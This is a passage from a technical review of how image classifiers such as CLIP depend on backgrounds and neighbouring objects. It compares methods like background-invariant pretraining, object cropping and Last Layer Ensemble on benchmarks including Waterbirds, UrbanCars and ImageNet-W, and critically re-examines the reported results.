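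Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in training data and patch size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore picked out 11 groups of models in which only transformer size varied. Moving to a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average; it rose in 12 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one.

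That average decline comes from the nine comparisons among SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, all trained on Google's WebLI data, in which worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points on average. In the other 17, it rose by an average of 1.5 points, so the overall decline shouldn't be taken to mean that larger models generally do worse. Results also varied within groups. In one CLIP group, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the model grew. The 26 comparisons also overlap, because a group of four models supplies six of them. Size seems to be an unreliable way to improve worst-group accuracy, and something particular to the SigLIP models or their interaction with the class descriptions may explain most of the harm.

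The results for the separate groups in UrbanCars suggest that the neighbouring object matters more than the background. The table shows how accuracy in each kind of group correlates with the number of parameters and training images.

| Context that conflicts with the car | Parameters | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Neighbouring object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
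| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models tended to do better, by almost as much on images with a misleading background as on images with helpful context. The benefit was smaller when a nearby object was misleading, such as a cow next to a city car or a traffic light next to a pickup.

COVAR reports a similar pattern for backgrounds alone. Three CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on the LAION-2B collection of web images, misclassified 40.3%, 39.8% and 38.4% of the images with new backgrounds. Of these errors, 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% were background-driven, which is about 7% of all images for each model. The larger models were slightly more accurate overall but made background-driven errors about as often.

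#### Training data and patch size

Sarridis and colleagues found a more consistent relation with training data, as models trained on more images tended to do better in every UrbanCars group. They also found a large benefit from curation, the selection of image-caption pairs for quality. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. They attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone.

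Their other results make this hard to accept, and each average covers a different mix of architectures. DFN-2B, which is also curated, averaged 62.8%, almost the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B at 62.2%. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although only DataComp-1B is filtered and its models were far more accurate on ImageNet (77.3% versus 54.0%). Among ViT-B models with 16-pixel patches, the one trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scored 70.8%, while the one trained on DataComp-1B scored only 61.2%.

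Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets within seven groups of models that share a family, image resolution and patch size, and reported that larger and curated sets tended to do better. Curation may well help, but its usual effect is probably much smaller than 25 points. For ViT-L models with 14-pixel patches, the background drove 15.7% of errors on COVAR with two curated sets and 16.9% with LAION-2B.

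The evidence that smaller patches help is somewhat stronger. In seven pairs of models that differed only in patch size, going from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in all but one pair, by an average of 6.8 points across all seven. On CelebA's close-up portraits, the same change raised it slightly. The RIVAL10 result and most of the COVAR results also favor smaller patches. In OpenAI's original CLIP models, however, smaller patches helped on COVAR only when the object shrank. On new backgrounds, 15.6% of these models' errors were background-driven with 16-pixel patches, compared with 14.0% with 32-pixel patches. This suggests that smaller patches help mainly by letting the model recognize small objects.

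### Pretraining without mismatched captions

If CLIP's objective rewards recording the background, a different objective might not. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder without comparing an image to the wrong captions. Each encoder has a small added network that predicts the other encoder's embedding:

loss = ‖h_v(z_v) − z_t‖² + ‖h_t(z_t) − z_v‖²

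Here z_v and z_t are the embeddings of an image and its caption, and h_v and h_t are the added networks. In each term, training treats the embedding being predicted as fixed. A further penalty keeps the embeddings spread out, since otherwise the encoders could reach zero loss by giving every input the same output.

The method removes the need to tell two cows apart by their surroundings. But the image encoder must still predict the caption's embedding, and detecting a beach in the image helps it do that when the caption mentions one.

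Kuhn and colleagues compared LeVLJEPA with the CLIP and SigLIP losses, using the same ViT-B/16 design and 92 million image-caption pairs for all three. They froze each encoder, trained an output layer on the original ImageNet-9 images and tested it on images with swapped backgrounds. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies.

| Loss | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
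|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 18.7 points | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 18.1 points | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 17.2 points | 11.3 points |

LeVLJEPA lost the least accuracy relative to the original images, so they conclude that it is less sensitive to backgrounds. But that loss includes the effect of cutting and pasting, which the background gap removes. SigLIP has a slightly smaller gap, and for both models the gap is 12.4% of accuracy on Mixed-Same. LeVLJEPA's predictions were more reliable here because it was more accurate in all three conditions, but its main difference from SigLIP seems to be how well it handles composite images.

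LeVLJEPA also did worse at classifying images from class descriptions alone, which is what people usually use CLIP for. On ImageNet photographs, it scored 42.5%, compared with 47.3% for the model trained with CLIP's loss and 50.8% for the one trained with SigLIP's.

Multimodal chat systems instead pass such an encoder's vectors for all the patches to a language model. Kuhn and colleagues tried this with two small language models, Llama-1B and Qwen-1.5B, training only the network that connected them to the encoder. In one of their tests, POPE, the system has to say whether a given object is in the picture, and the right answer is yes half the time. With Qwen, LeVLJEPA's encoder gave 75.0% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the encoder trained with CLIP's loss and 70.4% for the one trained with SigLIP's. With Llama, its lead over the encoder trained with CLIP's loss was 1.1 points, which is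 smaller than the variation between runs.

A system can wrongly answer yes when there is no fork, either because it infers one from a dinner table or because it answers yes too often. With Llama, the two older losses produced far too many yes answers, so POPE can't show whether the new encoder relies less on context. The language models are also very small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

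### Training an encoder to ignore the background

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from the observation that CLIP's embedding of a scene is close to the sum of separate embeddings for the object and the background. They pasted objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 composites and computed

S = cosine similarity between v_ab and v_a + v_b

where v_ab is the embedding of the composite, v_a that of the object and v_b that of the background. For large-scale transformers of the ViT-B/16 design, S averaged 0.91 with SigLIP 2, 0.82 with CLIP, 0.72 after training on ImageNet labels and 0.66 with DINOv2, a successor to DINO.

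S can be high even if the object and scene embeddings don't add up to the composite's, because embeddings of natural images all point in roughly similar directions, as Zaazou and Thomas note. If any two embeddings had a cosine similarity of c, S would be 2c/√(2 + 2c) even for an object and a scene unrelated to the composite. With c = 0.8, S would be 0.84. Differences in S between models could therefore partly reflect differences in c.

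The method, called background-invariant anchor pretraining or BAP, needs only a rough version of the sum:

1. Cut out an object and paste it onto many random backgrounds.
2. Compute the embedding of each composite with the original encoder and average them. The result is the object's anchor.
3. Train the encoder so that the same object on any new background gets an embedding close to its anchor.
4. Freeze the encoder and train an output layer for the task.

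If each embedding is the sum of an object part and a background part, averaging an object's embeddings over K backgrounds leaves the object part plus an average background part. That average is nearly the same for every object, so it carries no information about the class. The remaining variance shrinks as 1/K, which Zaazou and Thomas confirmed in measurements.

BAP was tested on Waterbirds with the usual 95% match between bird and background, and again with a perfect match. A control encoder was trained on the same kind of composites, but with ordinary class labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP.

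| Encoder | 95% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary training on the composites | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% |

Large-scale pretraining does little to protect a classifier if the task's own data contain a perfect shortcut, as CLIP's 24.5% shows. The encoder has features for both the bird and the scenery, and nothing in the training data makes the new output layer rely on the bird rather than the scenery.

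Ordinary training on the composites achieved 47 of the 67 points that BAP gained with a perfect match, so showing the encoder birds on random backgrounds accounts for about 70% of the improvement, and the anchors account for the rest. Zaazou and Thomas believe their method is the first to exceed 90% in this setting, although AutoBackSwap, described earlier, scored about the same (92.2%). BAP's advantages are that it needed no unusual combinations, even to choose its settings, and that one encoder can serve several tasks.

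The anchors matter more outside the training composites. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on composites like those in training but 11.7% on real photographs. The encoder had learned to ignore backgrounds but had lost much of its information about objects.

With the proper anchors, BAP also helped on real photographs. On two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, it raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points. In the training set for NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied surroundings, every car was on grass and every truck was on water. BAP raised worst-group accuracy there by 30 points for a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, even though the model's pretraining had included other vehicles but no trucks. The encoder had apparently learned something about vehicles and backgrounds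 in general.

BAP still needs masks, but not many. With 50 cut-out objects, each placed on at least 16 backgrounds, worst-group accuracy stayed within 3 points of the result with about 5,000 objects. Replacing the masks with bounding boxes lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%, because each box includes some of the original background around the bird.

The method can't help when the misleading feature is part of the object, such as hair colour, or covers the whole image, such as a colour tint. It also makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas consider this acceptable for a classifier of birds or vehicles, but the encoder would be a poor choice for a class such as "lakeside".

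## Separating object and context at inference

The background-invariant pretraining described above makes an encoder worse at recognising scenery. A developer can instead leave the network as it is and remove the scenery from each new image before classifying it. The pipeline has up to five steps:

1. A detector or segmentation model proposes the objects in the image.
2. The program crops the image to each object's box, or fills everything outside its mask with grey.
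3. The classifier labels each of these candidate images separately.
4. The program picks the candidate most likely to show the labelled object.
5. Optionally, it combines this prediction with one from the whole image or the background.

The context penalties described earlier need masks only during training. This pipeline has to find the object in every image it classifies, so a bad mask or box can cause a wrong label.

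### Classifying the object alone

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first four steps with OCCAM, a pipeline that requires no classifier training. OCCAM's main segmentation model, HQES, learned from 151,000 images to outline objects without naming them. OCCAM fills the area outside each mask with grey, crops to the object, enlarges the crop and passes it to CLIP.

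A photograph of a bird may also produce masks for a branch, the water and the sky, so the choice of mask in the fourth step matters a great deal. Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways to choose. The first measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities from five CLIP models, and picks the candidate with the lowest average entropy. The second picks the candidate for which CLIP assigns the highest probability to the correct class. No deployed system could use the second rule, because it requires knowing the correct class, but it shows how well the masks would work if selection were nearly perfect.

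| Test (CLIP ViT-L/14) | No mask | Mask chosen by entropy | Mask chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unexpected backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The paper's main comparisons use the last column. They also compare a SigLIP model, which scores 78.5% on ImageNet-D, with LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal chat model that scores 73.3% without using the label.

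Using the label to choose a mask can inflate accuracy. With two classes, the answer is right whenever at least one candidate mask leads to the right prediction. If five candidates each led to an independent random prediction, the answer would be right 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% of the time. When Rubinstein and colleagues checked for this problem on Waterbirds, the chosen mask missed the bird in only 5 of 100 sampled images, and the true masks gave 96.7% accuracy, slightly more than the label-chosen ones. The inflation is therefore probably small on Waterbirds, but the check doesn't cover UrbanCars or ImageNet-D.

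Without the label, the pipeline still improved results on three of the four tests but worsened them on ImageNet-9. Picking the candidate that a single CLIP model scored with the highest confidence gave 78.6% on Waterbirds, worse than using no mask. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the entropy rule separated objects from backgrounds almost as well as the label did, with an AUC of 0.896 against 0.901. That test didn't predict the nine-point difference on Waterbirds, where the background often suggests the wrong class.

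Removing the background also left much of the accuracy gap on CounterAnimal. Without masks, CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on animals in uncommon surroundings than on animals in common ones. The gap was still 8.5 points even with masks chosen using the label.

### Missed objects and masks that carry information

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, built a similar pipeline called S2R2. A detector finds the object from a text prompt, and SAM outlines it. The prompt "full dog" is enough for a set of dog breeds, but no single phrase fits all the classes in Hard-ImageNet, so there S2R2 first classifies the whole image and prompts the detector with the most likely classes. If a misleading background keeps the right class off this list, the detector is not prompted with that class and may miss the object.

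S2R2 found no mask for about 10% of the Hard-ImageNet images and used the whole-image prediction for those. This fallback raised the object classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 94.2%. Classifying every whole image gave 97.3%, so looking only at the object didn't help on these familiar backgrounds.

In October 2025, Janouskova and colleagues introduced RCOR, which searches for any prominent object instead of a named class. Its detector, OWLv2, gives each box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. RCOR classifies the crops and picks the one with the largest product of objectness and classifier confidence. For example, it would pick a crop with an objectness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.5 (product 0.30) over one with 0.3 and 0.9 (product 0.27), although the classifier is more confident about the second.

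This weighting penalises incomplete or badly zoomed crops, but it can't identify which of several good crops shows the labelled object. On Hard-ImageNet, using only the chosen crop lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 76.4% for a small ConvNeXt and from 74.4% to 57.3% for SigLIP2. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the problem to localisation. Prompting the detector with the correct label raised accuracy from 79.2% to 85.5% for a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on crops and combined with the whole-image prediction. This is an optimistic estimate of what better localisation could achieve, since the prompt again contains the answer.

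Even an accurate mask can leave the object's shape visible in the background image. S2R2 includes a background classifier, trained on images with the object masked out. On the dog breeds, this classifier reached 50.8% accuracy when the mask followed the dog's outline, and did worse when the mask was a plain rectangle. On FungiTastic, a collection of mushroom photographs, keeping the outline roughly doubled accuracy, to 23.8%. The background prediction can therefore depend partly on the object's shape, in which case adding it to the object prediction counts the shape twice.

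The fill that replaces masked pixels can also lower accuracy. Some encoders do worse on plain backgrounds, as the grey-background tests on RIVAL10 showed. In S2R2, crops that kept the pixels around the object usually worked better than crops with those pixels masked out. The two exceptions were Spawrious and a version of Hard-ImageNet with constant backgrounds. But unmasked crops also keep some context, so their advantage doesn't show how much the fill lowers accuracy.

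### When context is legitimate evidence

Even a perfect crop of the object can be ambiguous. In the log-odds example, the bird's appearance contributed log-odds of 2. Suppose fog or distance reduces this to 0.3, while the background still matches the class in 95% of images and contributes 2.94.

| Log-odds from the object | Object alone | With a matching background | With a conflicting background |
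|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clear) | 88% | 99% | 28% |
| 0.3 (ambiguous) | 57% | 96% | 7% |

Each entry is the probability given to the true class. For the ambiguous bird, the object alone gives a probability only slightly above 50%. If the 95% match also holds where people use the model, ignoring the background discards most of the available evidence.

The background can help identify mushrooms, because many species grow in particular habitats. BioCLIP, a vision-language model for biology, scored 18.6% on FungiTastic with whole images and 13.6% with RCOR's crops. Poor localisation may explain part of the drop.

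#### How many images need their background?

Xiao and colleagues estimate that about 35% of ImageNet-9 images need their background to be classified correctly. This estimate combines two groups of images. In the first, the background alone is enough for a correct prediction but the object alone is not. In the second, the classifier needs both, which fits the idea that context and object provide complementary evidence.

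However, the test of the object alone was Mixed-Rand, where eight out of nine backgrounds come from a different class. A classifier can misclassify an object there because the new background is misleading, even if it would recognise the object without any background, as with the clear bird in the table.

Black backgrounds avoid that problem, though they also make images unusual. For the network trained on the larger nine-class set, accuracy was 12.2 points lower with black backgrounds than with the original ones, and 20.7 points lower with random backgrounds. The share of images that need context is therefore probably well below 35%, but not negligible.

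#### Removing a feature that adds no information

Removing context can hurt accuracy even when the object fully determines the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives an example with two object features, z₁ and z₂. The correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, so s adds no information once z₁ and z₂ are known. The training set has one example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Among the weights that fit this example, training chooses those with the smallest sum of squares.

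| Model | Learned rule | The same rule without s | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without s | 2z₁ | 2z₁ | 4 |
| With s | z₁ + s | 2z₁ + αz₂ | 2 |

The example contains no information about z₂, whose correct weight is 2. The model without s gives it a weight of 0, while the model with s in effect gives it a weight of α. If α is 1.5, removing s increases the error in this weight from 0.5 to 2. If α is −1, removing s reduces the error from 3 to 2. Whether removing s helps depends on how the spurious feature relates to the parts of the object that the training data did not cover.

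Khani and Liang trained small networks on 1,000 CelebA portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One network also received a label for earrings as input.

| Group | Share of images | With the earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
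| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered accuracy by one point on average but by 11 points for people with both lipstick and earrings. It still succeeded by worst-group accuracy, which rose 26 points. In another CelebA test, removing hair colour as an input made a network depend slightly more on earrings, so removing one cue can increase reliance on another.

These networks are only a loose analogy for segmentation, because Khani and Liang removed the earrings label but left the earrings visible in the portraits. Their results also concern retraining, which lets a classifier trained on object crops shift weight to another feature. OCCAM leaves CLIP unchanged, so its CLIP can't make that shift.

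More data can reduce the loss of accuracy. The difference between the networks with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew in a test with pairs of handwritten digits. Khani and Liang also used the network with the earrings label to classify 50,000 unlabelled portraits, then trained a second network, without the earrings label, on those classifications. The second network reached 83.2% accuracy overall and 58.7% on the earrings-only group, recovering most of the lost average accuracy and keeping nearly all of the improvement for the worst group.

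#### Two tests that reward opposite behaviour

Background-swap tests can't measure how much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring context, because they use recognisable objects and uninformative or misleading backgrounds. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) therefore added an object-disambiguation test to their background-invariance test. The background-invariance test places clear objects on unrelated backgrounds. The object-disambiguation test always uses matching backgrounds, but blur, fog or another corruption makes the object hard to recognise.

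One study trained 170 convolutional networks on objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds and another 170 on objects pasted onto scenes. Networks that did better on the background invariance test tended to do worse on the disambiguation test, with correlations of −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. Group DRO and other methods meant to make networks ignore misleading cues improved background invariance but hurt disambiguation. The disambiguation test favours heavy use of context because its backgrounds are never wrong, so it can't show how much context a real application should use.

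Ying and colleagues propose that a network should represent object and background separately, giving the object a large weight and the background a small positive one. The log-odds example shows why this could work. Suppose the network counts only 30% of the background's log-odds of 2.94, or 0.88.

| Log-odds from the object | With a matching background | With a conflicting background |
|---|---|---|
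| 2 | 95% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 36% |

The background still determines the prediction for the ambiguous bird but can no longer change it for the clear one. To encourage such weights, Ying and colleagues added training images with random backgrounds and images with only a background. On each dataset, this improved results on one test and matched strong existing methods on the other.

### Combining object and context predictions

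RCOR combines its whole-image and crop predictions without training a new component. It multiplies the confidence of the whole-image prediction by the highest objectness score in the image, multiplies the confidence of the crop prediction by the chosen crop's objectness score, and uses the prediction with the larger product. If the chosen crop has the highest objectness score, RCOR picks the more confident prediction.

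In one example, CLIP labelled a crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole image "car" with 80%, so RCOR correctly answered "car". In another, CLIP labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole image "tennis ball" with 89%, and RCOR correctly answered "apple".

The table gives results for the small ConvNeXt without fine-tuning. The centre crop is a standard step that cuts off the edges of the image, regardless of where the object is.

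| Test images | Whole image | Centre crop | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard-ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |

The combination was never worse than the whole image here, and it did much better on the three shifted test sets. But the centre crop achieved nearly all of the gain on ObjectNet and most of it on CounterAnimal, so enlarging the middle of the picture may explain much of both improvements. Finding the object made a much larger difference on ImageNet-A.

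For SigLIP2, object crops lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 77.2%, and the combination raised it to 82.4%. EVA-02, a very large supervised network, did slightly worse on ImageNet with the combination than with whole images (89.3% against 90.1%), but gained 2.4 points on ImageNet-A.

Part of any gain from combining an object classifier with a whole-image classifier comes simply from using two classifiers. In the S2R2 experiments on FungiTastic, one whole-image classifier scored 43.5%, and adding an object classifier raised this to 48.7%. But two whole-image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point scored 47.8% together, and two object classifiers scored 48.2%. Most of the five-point gain could therefore have been achieved without separating object from context.

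When the background is systematically misleading, keeping context lowers accuracy. On Spawrious, a ResNet-50 scored 80.9% on whole images, 96.4% when trained and tested on object crops, and 91.9% with RCOR's combination of object and context.

### Knowing when context deserves trust

In the log-odds example, if the bird contributes L and a conflicting background contributes −2.94, a classifier that uses the whole image is right only when L exceeds 2.94. A rule that picks the more confident of the object and whole-image predictions uses the object prediction when L exceeds 2.94 − L, the whole-image log-odds for the wrong class. The rule is therefore right whenever L exceeds 1.47, or 81% confidence, which is half the log-odds the whole-image classifier needs.

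The rule does correspondingly worse when the bird looks like the wrong class and the background is right. The whole-image classifier still predicts the right class until the misleading object evidence reaches 2.94, but the rule does so only until it reaches 1.47. This calculation assumes that both confidences are accurate. In the Spawrious training images, each dog breed usually appears against its own kind of background, so a network trained on them can be far too confident in the background when the pairing changes. The rule then chooses the wrong prediction more often.

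S2R2 tried several other rules, including averaging the class scores, using the object prediction whenever its confidence passes a threshold, and learning a weight for each class. Rescaling the confidences to match accuracy more closely almost always helped. Learned weights usually worked best on mushrooms, where context was useful in training, but no rule was best on every dataset. Janouskova and colleagues also found in the RCOR experiments that learned combinations don't carry over well to different data. Always picking the better of the object and whole-image predictions would have scored 53.6% on FungiTastic, nearly five points more than the actual combination.

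A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether the context is relevant. In one FungiTastic photograph, the background classifier confidently named the right species even though the mushroom was masked out. It probably relied on a hand in the picture, since a training photograph from another year showed a similar view. Janouskova and colleagues advise against eating a mushroom when the object prediction is uncertain, even if the other classifiers are confident.

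A developer can avoid such accidents by deciding in advance which context to use. In another RCOR experiment, the program adjusted the object prediction by how often each species occurs in the recorded habitat, which raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%. A hand in the background can't affect the habitat record, but the species found in a habitat can differ between regions, so the adjustment can still cause errors.

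How much weight a classifier should give context depends on how often the context matches the class in the images it will be used on. A match rate of 95% justifies a weight of 2.94 in log-odds, a rate of 70% justifies 0.85, and a rate of 50% justifies zero. Estimating this rate requires a collection of photographs, but they don't need labels. If the object classifier is right 88% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the background, its predictions will agree with the background in 84% of images when the match rate is 95%, and in 50% when the match rate is 50%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, the source of the log-odds rule, builds a method on a similar idea. RCOR and S2R2 don't estimate the rate from the images they classify. Even an accurate rate describes only the collection as a whole, so it can't identify which photograph shows an ambiguous waterbird standing on land.

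## Errors that remain after background reliance is reduced

A classifier that ignored the background completely would give a waterbird the same label on land as on water, but that label might be wrong. Let f(o, b) be the label it predicts for object o on background b, and let y(o) be the correct label.

- Invariance: f(o, b) = f(o, b′) for every pair of backgrounds b and b′.
- Correctness: f(o, b) = y(o) for every background b.

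If a classifier labels an object correctly on every background, its prediction is invariant to the background, because the correct label stays the same. But an invariant prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a background gap of zero on ImageNet-9, but its accuracy is 11%.

Closing the background gap would remove 14.3 of the 24.4 points of error on random backgrounds for Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained on nine classes, but only 6.0 of 23.7 points for their ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. Cutting out objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds causes some of the remaining error.

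Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, removed the background from Waterbirds images before classifying them. Averaged over a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, so the networks still misclassified about one bird in seven in the worst group. The editing may have caused some of these errors, since accuracy on birds that had matching backgrounds fell from 98.1% to 93.0%.

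Correct predictions can also depend on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* shows an example in which CLIP correctly labels a water ouzel, a bird that lives beside streams, but relies mainly on the water around it.

### Another shortcut takes over

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to test whether suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. The background and the neighbouring object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, and both conflict in only 0.25%.

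The table shows reported results for ResNet-50s trained without context labels. The second column gives average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. The next two columns give the drop from that average, in percentage points, when one context feature conflicts with the car. The last column is calculated from the reported results.

| Training method | Training mix | Lost when background conflicts | Lost when neighbour conflicts | Accuracy when both conflict |
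|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 28.4% |
| Mixup | 98.3% | 12.6 | 9.3 | 36.5% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 10.1% |
| LfF | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 34.0% |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 55.8% |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 42.5% |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 50.6% |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 45.9% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 90.8% |

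LfF, JTT (Just Train Twice) and EIIL use a network's behaviour early in training to infer which images break the usual pattern. The shortcut that JTT and EIIL suppressed depended on whether that network had trained for one or two epochs (passes over the data). After one epoch, the standard network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the neighbouring object in 60.6%. After two, both figures were about 71%. The network's mistakes therefore mostly identify unusual backgrounds after one epoch and include more of the unusual neighbours after two.

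Correct context labels also left a gap when they covered only one of the two features. These are the results for group DRO:

| Context labels | Lost when background conflicts | Lost when neighbour conflicts | Accuracy when both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and neighbour | 10.9 | 3.6 | 75.2% |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 39.5% |
| Neighbour only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 40.8% |

#### Does the second shortcut really become stronger?

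Li and colleagues interpret a larger loss as greater reliance on the other shortcut. But the loss can grow even if the network gives that shortcut the same weight as before. Suppose the car adds 4 to the log-odds of the true class, and each context feature adds or subtracts 2.94.

| Context | Probability of the true class, both contexts used | Probability of the true class, background ignored |
|---|---|---|
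| Only the neighbour conflicts | 98% | 74% |
| Both conflict | 13% | 74% |

In the first row, the matching background had been cancelling out the misleading neighbour. Once the classifier ignores the background, the neighbour harms the prediction more, although its log-odds are still 2.94. The same change greatly improves predictions when both contexts conflict.

DI, another method in the study, shows this pattern. With background labels only, it lost 27.0 points when just the neighbour conflicted and 25.2 when both the neighbour and the background did, as we would expect from a network that ignores backgrounds. Standard training lost 11.3 and 68.5 points in the same comparison. So some of the "Whac-A-Mole" results probably come from losing the background as a helpful cue. They still matter to a user, because accuracy falls on images where the background would have corrected the error.

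That explanation doesn't work for CutMix. The CutMix network's accuracy fell from 28.4% to 10.1% when both contexts conflicted, so the network must have given context more weight relative to the car. This is consistent with the earlier argument that the proportions of scenery in a CutMix image can predict its label.

#### The watermark on cardboard boxes

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one, so ordinary validation can't reveal this shortcut.

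The ImageNet-W test set adds a transparent watermark, in characters meaning "shortcut", to every validation image. The watermark affects predictions even though its characters differ from those in the training images. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the tested models, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7. CLIP was less affected, with a large version losing 4.4 points overall and gaining 12 on cartons. Its pretraining data may explain the remaining effect, since similar carton photographs appear in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train some CLIP models.

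The loss in overall accuracy probably overstates reliance on the shortcut. For the ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points while accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so most of the new errors seem to involve other classes. The watermark covers the centre of the image, where ImageNet's objects usually are, and may simply obscure them.

Li and colleagues then retrained only the output layer of a ResNet-50, with augmentations that each target one shortcut. Stylized-ImageNet, in the fourth column, tests for reliance on texture.

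| Augmentation | Lost with a watermark | Gained on cartons | Lost on Stylized-ImageNet | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Style transfer | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each augmentation helped with the shortcut it targeted, but style transfer and background replacement both increased the gain on cartons. Li and colleagues suggest that style transfer can make a watermark more prominent. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of cartons, so the increase from 30 to 36 points is three images. Many of the changes in background gap are also small. For example, Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and AugMix each increased it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. These results are much weaker evidence for the Whac-A-Mole pattern than those from UrbanCars.

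Large-scale pretraining gave mixed results. Li and colleagues tested SWAG, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on 3.6 billion images. When they trained only a new output layer, it lost 19.8 points on ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions, compared with 50.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet. But its background gap was 10.4 points, nearly twice that of the ImageNet-trained model. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the gap was only 4.4 points, so the pretraining data alone can't explain the larger gap.

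#### A separate output layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, has three parts:

1. One encoder produces features for all the images.
2. Several output layers each learn from images with a single kind of augmentation, such as style transfer, and one learns from unedited images.
3. A further layer learns to recognise the kind of augmentation. At test time, its prediction determines how much weight each output layer gets.

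The separate layers matter because the augmentations can interfere with one another. A single output layer trained on all of them lost 66.8 points on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 61.0 for the ensemble. However, the single layer lost less on ImageNet-R, 52.6 points compared with the ensemble's 54.9.

Last Layer Ensemble reduced every gap relative to standard training in these tests, but the developer has to know the kinds of shortcut in advance. On UrbanCars, the augmentations exchanged backgrounds and neighbouring objects between classes. This breaks the same two correlations that the test breaks, but the method does not address any others.

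#### Later tests of the same methods

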